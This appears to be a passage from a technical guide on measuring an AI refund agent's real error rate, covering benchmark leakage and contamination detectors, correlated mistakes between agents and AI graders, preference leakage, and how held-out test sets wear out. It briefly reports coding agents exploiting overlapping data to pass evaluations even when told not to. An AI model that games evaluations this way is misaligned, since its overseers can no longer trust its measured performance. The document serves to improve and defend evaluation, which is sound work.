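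An easier method is to show a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text.

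Qwen's results on MATH-500 are hard to explain without a leak. If mathematical ability had let Qwen guess how those problems end, it would probably have done the same for some problems on LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen model. Instead, both models completed 0% of the LiveMathBench problems, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same contrast between old and new mathematics tests. On general-knowledge questions, they found that the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over a Llama model.

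The 54.6% is not an estimate of c, because some problems are easy to complete without having seen them. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems. A model may also have trained on a problem without being able to recite it. Tu and colleagues treat a completed problem as strong evidence of a leak, but warn that the method can miss tests whose content the model saw in paraphrased form. The method also doesn't measure how much the leak raised the model's score.

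The leak probably distorted some research on training. Several studies had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the reward was random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, but when they switched to newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve memorized answers. A Qwen model's gain on an old mathematics test therefore isn't enough to show that a training method works.

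### How later training changes the gain

A leak that seems harmless after pretraining can start to matter later. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on another 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions near the beginning. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones.

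The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' separate training questions, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with GRPO. After this training, the contaminated models scored over 2 points higher in all but one of the reported comparisons, and the largest gap was 4 points. So a check right after pretraining would have missed a leak that later inflated the score.

After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so part of their gain was real. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked questions were good training material because they were in exactly the format of the test.

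This study's margins of error don't include variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps of 2 to 4 points. The gaps may also be smaller than the true effect of leakage. The study treats the original Qwen2.5 models as clean, but other researchers believe GSM8K leaked widely into pretraining data. If these models had already trained on the test, the comparison measures only the effect of training on it again.

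Every question on the two tests leaked (c = 100%), yet the scores rose by only a few points. Fine-tuning on answers can have a larger effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary examples plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. That model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone.

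The evidence on reinforcement learning tasks is mixed. In the same study, adding the benchmark questions to a short GRPO run made no significant difference. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did find a difference in *From Representation to Readout*. They mixed 64 MATH-500 questions into a set of 640 training tasks and kept 64 others out. With training, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the leaked questions and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The final gap of 8.2 points has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.9, and more than half of it comes from the model getting worse on unseen questions. The result suggests that such leaks can affect scores, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect.

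### What membership tests measure

A membership test checks whether a particular case was in a model's training data. Most such tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Pretraining and fine-tuning raise the probability of the training text, so the model's loss, which falls as probability rises, should be lower on a leaked case than on a new one. The simplest detector measures the average loss over a whole answer. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely words, and a third, LiRA, compares the model with a reference model.

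The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen leaked case above a randomly chosen new one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on leaked answers. Simple probability detectors then had an AUROC of about 0.73, and LiRA had 0.89. After 156 steps of further training with GRPO on questions that weren't in the benchmarks, the simple detectors were close to 0.5, and LiRA had fallen to 0.80 in the main comparison.

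After GRPO training on clean data, the leak still inflated scores but became harder to detect. The contaminated model averaged 45.6%, while a model with the same training but no leak averaged 40.5%. The gap shrank from 8.8 points to about 5 points, and simple detectors eventually became useless.

More fine-tuning on clean examples didn't hide the leak, so the model hadn't just forgotten the leaked answers. GRPO hid the leak by making the model more confident on questions it hadn't seen, until they looked like the leaked ones. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a standard feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the model. In a shorter run, the loss detector's AUROC fell by 0.14 with clipping and by only 0.02 without it.

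Leaks are even harder to detect when they happen in the final stage of training. The same researchers took models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them only on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, and even LiRA averaged only 0.59 across the models. The training raised the model's confidence on similar unseen questions by about as much as on the leaked ones.

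Dai and colleagues compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in separate runs from the same model. The loss detector's AUROC was 0.91 after two rounds of fine-tuning on the leaked questions and solutions, but 0.49 after RLVR on the same questions. The reward in RLVR depended only on the final answer, so training never pushed the model towards the written solution that the detector examined. The model's loss on the solutions rose by the same amount for leaked and unseen questions. The same RLVR run produced the 8.2-point accuracy gap, so a detector performing at chance doesn't show that a leak had no effect on the score.

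### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a test called Self-Critique, which uses a different clue. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers to a rewarded question until it solves the question in much the same way each time. Self-Critique checks whether the model can still do it differently:

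1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most likely next word.
2. It receives its own answer back, with an instruction to solve the question another way.
3. The detector measures how uncertain the model was at each word of both answers.
4. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the detector flags the question as leaked. Answers of different lengths count as less similar.

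The test requires word probabilities, but those of the three most likely words at each step are nearly enough. A buyer whose vendor provides only finished text can't run it.

Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while the older detectors mostly scored around 0.5. Self-Critique still ranks a new question above a leaked one about a third of the time. The results for the two AIME competitions in the study are also very uncertain, because each competition has only 30 problems, half of them leaked. Chance could easily shift a result by 0.1. Self-Critique also did worse on questions with stronger signs of an earlier pretraining leak, which makes public benchmarks particularly difficult.

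A later method, *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), removes key information from a question and measures how much the model's internal activations change, compared with the change for similar questions. On its best released model, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 and caught 46% of the leaked questions while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones.

That result may be inflated. The leaked questions came from the models' training sets and the new ones all came from AIME 2026, so LaRA may partly be detecting differences between the two collections. A "blind baseline", a classifier given only the text and no access to the model, can help check this. If it can also separate the two groups, LaRA's high accuracy is little evidence that it detects training. Dai and colleagues used a blind baseline in their work on detecting pretraining data. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of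 Reasoning* (2026) proposes another detector, based on the loss of variety in a model's answers.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose the vendor runs a detector with LaRA's best error rates on the retailer's 1,000 test requests, 300 of which leaked. The detector flags 138 leaked requests and 35 new ones. If the vendor removes all 173, the remaining 827 still include 162 leaked requests, or 20%. The measured error rises from 19% to about 21%, well below the 25% error on new requests.

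So a flagged request probably did leak (138 of 173, or 80%), but an unflagged one may still have leaked. If the detector did no better than chance, a negative result wouldn't change the odds. A chance-level detector set to flag 5% of new requests would flag about 5% of any test, even one that had leaked completely, and the vendor could honestly report finding no sign of contamination.

We can also estimate c from the number of flags, using the same algebra as for the pass rate. The share flagged is 0.46c + 0.05(1 − c), and setting this to 17.3% gives c = 30%. But this works only if the detector's catch rate is accurate for this agent. On another model, the best combination of LaRA and Self-Critique caught 31% of leaked questions. At that rate, the same 173 flags would imply that 47% of the requests had leaked.

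A negative result from a leak detector is useful only if the detector has caught the same kind of leak in a model with similar training. Llama's low completion rate on MATH-500 is good evidence that it can't recite most of the test. It's much weaker evidence that Llama never trained on a paraphrase, and no evidence about what an agent might find by searching.

A developer can measure the detector's catch rate by planting a leak. It could write 200 realistic refund requests, put a random half of them into the training data, and check after the final stage of training whether the detector can tell the halves apart. The result would apply only to the route by which the requests entered training, so a developer that planted them as fine-tuning examples wouldn't learn much about how well the detector catches leaks through reinforcement learning.

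The retailer can't run this experiment on a vendor's model, but it can ask which routes the vendor checked for leaks, at what stage of training, and what share of known leaks the detector caught. If the vendor has no answers, the retailer is better off testing the agent on requests that arrived after its training ended. Even then, it should report results for new and returning customers separately, since the agent's training data may include some of the returning customers.

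## Graders that share the agent's blind spots

Suppose the retailer tests its agent only on requests that arrived after training, and grades the responses with an AI judge that the agent was never trained to satisfy. The pass rate can still be too high if the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent. For example, the refund policy may allow returns within 30 days of delivery, while both models count from the date of the order. The agent refuses a customer who returned a coat 33 days after ordering it and 28 days after receiving it, and the judge passes the refusal. The two models may share this mistake because they learned from similar text, or because one of them wrote training examples for the other.

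### Counting shared mistakes

Let A be 1 if the agent gets a case wrong and 0 if not, and let G be 1 if the grader's verdict is wrong and 0 if not. The product AG is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the probability of a shared failure. By definition, the covariance of A and G is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = P(agent wrong) × P(grader wrong) + covariance

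When the agent and the grader fail on the same case, the grader accepts a wrong result, which is a false pass. If each fails on 10% of 1,000 refunds and their failures are uncorrelated, 10 wrong refunds pass.

Covariances are easier to compare when converted to a correlation, φ, which can't exceed 1. If the agent's error rate is e and the grader's is g, the covariance is φ × √(e(1 − e) × g(1 − g)). When both rates are 10%, the covariance is 0.09φ.

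Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of AI judges classifying sentences in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nobody has shown that an agent and its grader have the same correlation, so the figure is only an illustration here. It gives a covariance of 0.39 × 0.09 = 0.035. Adding the 0.010 expected under independence gives a joint error rate of 0.045, or about 45 wrong refunds that pass.

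| Correlation (φ) | Wrong refunds accepted | Right refunds rejected | Measured error | False-pass rate (f) | Wrong-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 18% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 | 11% | 45% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The grader's verdicts are 90% correct in all three rows. The measured error is closest to the true 10% in the middle row, but the grader in that row passes nearly half of the agent's mistakes.

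### Why separate development isn't enough

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago with multi-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Some advocates also proposed running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever they agreed, which saves checking it by hand. A business that uses one language model to grade another relies on much the same assumption of independence.

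*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before all 27 were run on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs.

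Not all the students' mistakes were careless. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom doesn't explain them.

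The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not hold for other software. Some supporters of the method attacked the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless.

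Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this happens. They define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share of all potential developers whose program would fail on it. If two developers work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

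The covariance is therefore the variance of difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and it can't be negative.

An agent and its grader can tend to fail on the same requests without any contact between the two models, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose that neither ever fails on 800 of the retailer's 1,000 requests, and that on the other 200 each fails half the time, independently of the other. Each then fails on 100 requests, or 10%. If their failures were independent across all 1,000 requests, they would fail together on 10. They actually fail together on a quarter of the hard requests, which is 50, or five times as many.

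Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be zero or negative. For example, suppose the grader uses warehouse inspection records and has its own set of 200 hard requests, those with incomplete records. If the two groups overlap only by chance, 40 requests are hard for both, and the expected number of shared failures is 10, the same as if the agent and grader failed independently. If the groups don't overlap, the expected number is zero. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware.

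So it helps to choose a deliberately different method, whereas having two teams use the same method only ensures that they don't copy each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and conclude that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability, but that engineers have to assess the actual dependence in each system, which is hard.

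### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Unlike a second program, a grader sees the agent's answer. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Variation in Verification* that an AI judge without a reference solution often works out its own answer first and then compares it with the agent's. Such a judge passes a wrong answer if it reached the same one.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

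If two models choose the same wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, that is only weak evidence that they have something in common, because a tempting wrong option can attract unrelated models. Whatever its cause, the agreement is still a problem when one of those models grades the other.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A strong agent and a strong judge from two leading companies may therefore be less independent than they seem. Some models with different names may also be largely the same underneath. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

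They also used leading models as judges, with each one's answers serving as the answer key for the others. Such a judge gives credit for wrong answers that match its own, and withholds credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, mainly because they got credit for shared wrong answers, and the effect was stronger if they came from the same provider as the judge. More accurate models scored too low, mainly because their right answers were marked wrong. A judge can therefore overrate the retailer's current agent and underrate a better replacement.

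### What a panel of judges adds

A common response is to use several judges and take a majority vote. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label.

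To measure how much the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and each pair has correlation φ. The average of their errors then has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average of n independent judges has variance σ² / n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18, so the nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred such judges would provide less information than three independent ones. At the same correlation, a panel of three, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used to check their training judges, would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

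The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. Nearly all would have been right if the judges had been independent. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical confusions from the votes, but across four datasets these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and simulated accuracy. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

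Three of the four datasets were language inference, and in the fourth the judges chose the better of two answers. None of these tasks is agent work, so the correlation could be quite different for refund decisions. The human labels are also debatable in places. If 55 people prefer one label and 45 another, nine models that side with the 45 haven't clearly made a mistake. But debatable labels can't fully explain the correlation, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

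Kohli also found that human disagreement about an item, used as a measure of its difficulty, explained only 7% of the accuracy gap, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of the items. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, who trace all the dependence to difficulty, because they define difficulty as the chance that a developer from a given population will fail. Here the population is language models, and a sentence pair that is easy for people can still be hard for nearly every model. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

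A panel removes mistakes that only one or two of its members make. But on a case that most models get wrong, Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong verdict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested the legal knowledge of 15 models and found that their majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

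### When one model trained the other

Developers often train a new model on text that an existing model has written. If a business then uses the existing model as a judge, it may favour the new model for habits the new model learned from it. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against each other.

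The preference leakage score compares two judges. It measures how much higher a student's win rate is under its own teacher than under the average of both judges. A score of 20% means, for instance, that a student that wins 50% of comparisons on average wins 60% under its teacher and 40% under the other judge. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

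| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the data | 23.6% |
| The teacher of the model that wrote the data | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model of the same series | 8.9% |
| A model of the same family from a different series | 2.8% |

The second row means that the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model with little loss. A vendor could therefore train its agent on text from a small open model without knowing that the model had been trained on a well-known judge's outputs. The bias also grew steadily with the share of such text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

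The judges didn't seem to recognise their students, and their guesses were about as good as chance when Li and colleagues asked them directly. But a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers carried traces of their origin. In one pairing, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, showed the least leakage.

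These scores describe preferences between two answers, so they can't be converted into a false-pass rate. They also don't show which judge was right. A low score doesn't prove fairness either: GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero, but two judges that shared a bias would too. For refunds, leakage probably affects whether a judge finds a reply clear and kind more than whether it accepts a payment of the wrong amount.

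### How relatedness and skill change what a judge misses

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured false passes directly. They had language models check solutions to nine sets of problems. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. Their main measure, "verifier gain", is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. For the refund agent, this equals the true error rate minus the wrong-pass share, or 10% − 1.1% = 8.9 points with the retailer's original grader.

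Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checking other families' work. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more of one model's mistakes the other accepted, even across families.

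One reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. The model probably can't easily detect a mistake that remains after such a check, so asking the same model again won't help much.

Kohli's results give less reason to rely on switching to a judge from another model family. Pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. The two results are compatible, since a judge from another family can be better than the agent's own model and still miss many of the same mistakes. Comparing two models' answers directly is more informative than knowing which companies made them.

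The agent's skill, as well as its relationship to the judge, affects how many of its errors the judge catches. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the verifier mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. The strong model and the verifier come from the same developer, so relatedness could account for some of the drop. But Zhou and colleagues found the same general pattern with nearly all of their 15 verifiers, in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning.

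One explanation for why verifiers miss strong models' mistakes is that those mistakes are harder to see. A weak model's wrong solution often contains a contradiction or another visible slip, while a strong model may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion. A better verifier doesn't necessarily solve this. On strong models' solutions, GPT-4o improved results little more than a verifier with 7 billion parameters did.

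If this carried over to refunds, the judge could pass more wrong refunds from a better agent. Suppose the retailer replaces an agent that makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 requests with one that makes 50, and the judge's false-pass rate rises from 32% to 83%. The number of wrong refunds that pass rises from 32 to about 42, while the number the judge catches falls from 68 to about 8. The agent's error rate therefore appears to fall by a factor of eight, although it has only halved.

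The results only partly fit Eckhardt and Lee's model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, harder problems mainly made verifiers reject more right answers, often because the verifier's own solution was wrong. Gupta and Joshi quote rejection rates for right answers of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The share of wrong answers that verifiers accepted had no clear relation to difficulty. A judge's errors can therefore cluster on hard cases without all being false passes, so the retailer needs to measure false passes and false rejections separately.

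### Graders that are likely to fail on different cases

The agent's own model with a new prompt is the least promising grader. A grader from another company is usually better, but the retailer should ask the vendor which models wrote the agent's training data and which models those learned from. If nobody knows, the retailer should assume some overlap between the grader and the agent's training.

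A judge is more likely to catch mistakes when a result is easier to check than to produce. In Lu and colleagues' tests, checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a model can test a finished solution against the rules. It helped least with questions of fact, because a model that lacks the fact can't check the answer either. In a refund case, a judge with the right records can easily check the sum owed, but it may find it as hard as the agent does to decide whether the policy covers an unusual return.

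Ordinary code doesn't have a language model's bias toward fluent answers. But it can have the same blind spots as whoever wrote it, so the retailer loses much of the benefit if it asks the agent's model to write the checks. A model that counts the 30 days from the order date is likely to write a program that does the same.

The information available to a grader matters at least as much as how the grader works. Warehouse inspection reports, shipping records and the payment system's log could reveal mistakes, such as the refund for the worn coat, that neither a model nor a person could find by reading the conversation. These records also have gaps, but there is no obvious reason for them to be concentrated in the cases that are difficult for the agent.

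People are also likely to err on different cases than language models do, particularly if they can examine the goods. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the language inference tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so the true figure could be lower. People are too expensive to grade every refund, but many checks can be done without them. To catch the mistake about the 30-day rule, the retailer needs only the courier's delivery date and a few lines of code by someone who has read the policy.

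## What has to be held out, and for how long

To measure the refund agent's true error rate, the retailer needs cases the agent hasn't learned from, a grader it hasn't learned to satisfy, and audit labels that weren't used to build either. Each removes only some of the errors in the estimate.

| What the retailer holds out | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases, row by row | Credit for repeating cases from its own training data | Credit for recognising a customer, a template or a near-copy |
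| All cases from some customers or templates | Credit for recognising those groups | Leaks through the vendor's earlier training |
| Cases that arrived after training ended | Leaks through any training | Returning customers, and seasonal changes in difficulty |
| A grader that never supplied reward, feedback or selection | False passes that the agent learned to get from the old grader | Mistakes that both graders miss |
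| Audit labels | Mistakes that the graders share, if the auditors can see them | The auditors' own mistakes, and chance in a small sample |
| A new test set after each round of decisions | Overfitting from repeated use | Differences in difficulty between the sets |

### Splitting by customer, template or date

The simplest split shuffles all past requests and sets 20% aside for testing. This works badly when requests come in related groups, such as several from the same customer. Suppose a customer has made three requests and one of them is in the test. The chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. For a customer with five requests, it is 99.8%. The agent has therefore trained on other requests from most of the repeat customers in the test.

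Agents often exploit such overlaps. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, AI judges found that coding agents had exploited overlapping people or devices in 82.5% of runs, and near-copies in 72.5%. Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the rate across all tasks only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so the split has to remove the overlap.

The retailer can link all requests that share a customer, an order or a template, and put each linked group entirely in training or entirely in the test. For a coding agent, the natural group is the code repository. The right grouping depends on what the agent will handle in use. Splitting by customer measures how well the agent handles new customers, but some of next month's requests will come from customers in the training data. If the agent gets 12% of requests wrong for new customers and 6% for returning ones, and 40% of requests come from returning customers,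 the overall error rate will be 9.6%.

Splitting the data by date comes closest to real use and also guards against test cases leaking into pretraining. The relevant date is the vendor's last update of any kind, which may be months after the model's announced training cutoff.

Grouped cases also contain less information than the same number of independent cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes a prediction contest whose roughly 4,000 test examples were all brain recordings from seven people. The formula for panels of judges applies here too. If 1,000 requests come from 200 customers with five each, and errors on the same customer's requests have a correlation of 0.2, the test provides as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 556, independent requests.

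### Keeping the grader and the labels out of development

A held-out grader must never have been used to provide the training reward, give feedback for a retry, or choose between versions. The last use is easy to overlook. If a developer trains ten versions against the old grader and ships the one with the highest pass rate under the new grader, that choice favours versions whose mistakes the new grader misses. An engineer can also spoil the grader without training anything, by reading its rejections and rewriting the agent's prompt until the rejections stop.

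For coding tasks, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests held-out unit tests that check different values from the tests the agent can see. These tests take little effort to write and can expose a program that only stores the expected answers. But if one person wrote both sets of tests and misunderstood the task, both sets will contain the same mistake.

The retailer should test the new grader before relying on it. *No Free Checker* lists three measures that researchers use: agreement with human labels, the performance of a system trained on the verifier, and the verifier's behaviour under reward hacking. The new grader still counts as held out after an agent is trained against it, provided the retailer discards that agent and uses nothing from it in the real one.

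Audit labels can also become unusable for measurement. Suppose an audit finds 20 false passes and an engineer repairs the grader until it rejects all 20. Those cases can no longer show how often the repaired grader errs. The retailer should therefore split each batch of audit labels at random, using one part for repairs and examples and the other only for measurement.

### Comparing old and new cases under old and new graders

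If the pass rate drops when the retailer switches to new cases and a new grader at the same time, it can't tell which change caused the drop. It can find out by grading both sets of cases with both graders.

Take the trained refund agent, whose old grader accepts 98% of right results and 60% of wrong ones. A new grader also accepts 98% of right results but only 10% of wrong ones. The agent gets 10% of new requests wrong and, because of a leak, only 4% of the old ones. From p = (1 − e)s + ef, the four pass rates are:

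| | Old grader | New grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 96.5% | 94.5% | 2.0 points |
| New cases | 94.2% | 89.2% | 5.0 points |
| Difference | 2.3 points | 5.3 points | |

The retailer should report the 89.2% and use the other three rates for diagnosis. The new grader's column gives the better measure of the leak, because the old grader passes most of the extra mistakes on new cases. The true error rate is 6 points higher on new cases than on leaked ones, but the measured difference is only 2.3 points with the old grader, compared with 5.3 with the new one. The row of new cases gives the better measure of verifier overlap, because the two graders differ only on wrong results and the agent produces more of those on new cases.

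The drop from 96.5% to 89.2% is 7.3 points, so the two problems' effects of 5.3 and 5.0 points can't be added, as they would total 10.3. The extra 3 points are the interaction, which equals the difference in the agent's error rates (6 points) times the difference in the graders' false-pass rates (50 points). An interaction therefore appears whenever both problems are present, and there is no unique way to divide the total drop between them.

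New cases may also be harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, mostly because its images were slightly harder. The researchers could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

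A control agent can help separate difficulty from a leak. The retailer needs an agent that never trained on the old cases or against the old grader, and should run it through the same four combinations. If the control's pass rate under the new grader falls by 2 points from the old cases to the new ones, the leak would account for about 3.3 points of the trained agent's 5.3-point drop. The control should be about as accurate as the trained agent, because a weak control would exaggerate the effect of difficulty. On new images for another photo test, CIFAR-10, the best classifier that Recht and colleagues list lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5.

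The control also shows whether the new grader is just stricter. If the control also scores 5 points lower under the new grader, the trained agent's 5-point drop is not evidence of verifier overlap. But if both graders count the 30-day return period from the wrong date, all four pass rates in the table will be too high, and only audit labels can reveal the error.

With 1,000 cases in each row, the 95% margin of error on the 5.3-point difference is about 2.4 points, so a leak that caused half that difference would be hard to tell from chance.

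### Why a held-out set wears out

Suppose the retailer tries 200 versions of its agent's prompt on the same 1,000 held-out requests, with a perfect grader, and each version has a true error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will have a measured error rate of about 7.4%. The retailer will ship that version and report that rate.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. In their experiments, reporting the winner's own score could overstate its performance and change which system looked worth deploying. Their remedy, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of versions when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of cases in two. It uses one part to weight the versions by their scores and the other to measure the weighted result. A simpler form of the same idea is to pick one version and score it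 once on new cases.

How far off can a score be? For k systems chosen without looking at the test, and n independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write as

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right side to 5% gives a margin of ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n) for k systems and n cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 points for one system and 6.7 points for 200, a small increase because the margin then depends only on the logarithm of k. These margins are cautious because they hold for any true error rate. For a single system with a 10% error rate, the usual approximation gives 1.9 points.

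The formula no longer applies directly when each choice depends on earlier scores. The developer tests a version, sees 90.3% and decides what to try next, and would have tried something else after 89.1%. The limit then has to cover every version that the developer might have reached. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out that a test with n cases has n + 1 possible scores, so there may be (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible systems by round k. The less the developer learns from each test, the fewer paths there are to cover. Counting the paths for 1,000 cases gives these 95% margins:

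| What the developer learns after each test | 10 versions | 200 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all versions were fixed in advance | 5.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Whether the version met a target, with at most three failures | 6.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Whether the version met a target | 7.3 points | 26.7 points |
| The exact score | 18 points | 83 points |

These guarantees cover the worst case, so actual errors are usually much smaller. But Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that shows the danger is real. Suppose each of the 1,000 test requests has one right answer, "refund" or "refuse". Without reading any of the requests, someone submits 200 lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list will get about 60% of the test requests right, but only about 50% of new ones.

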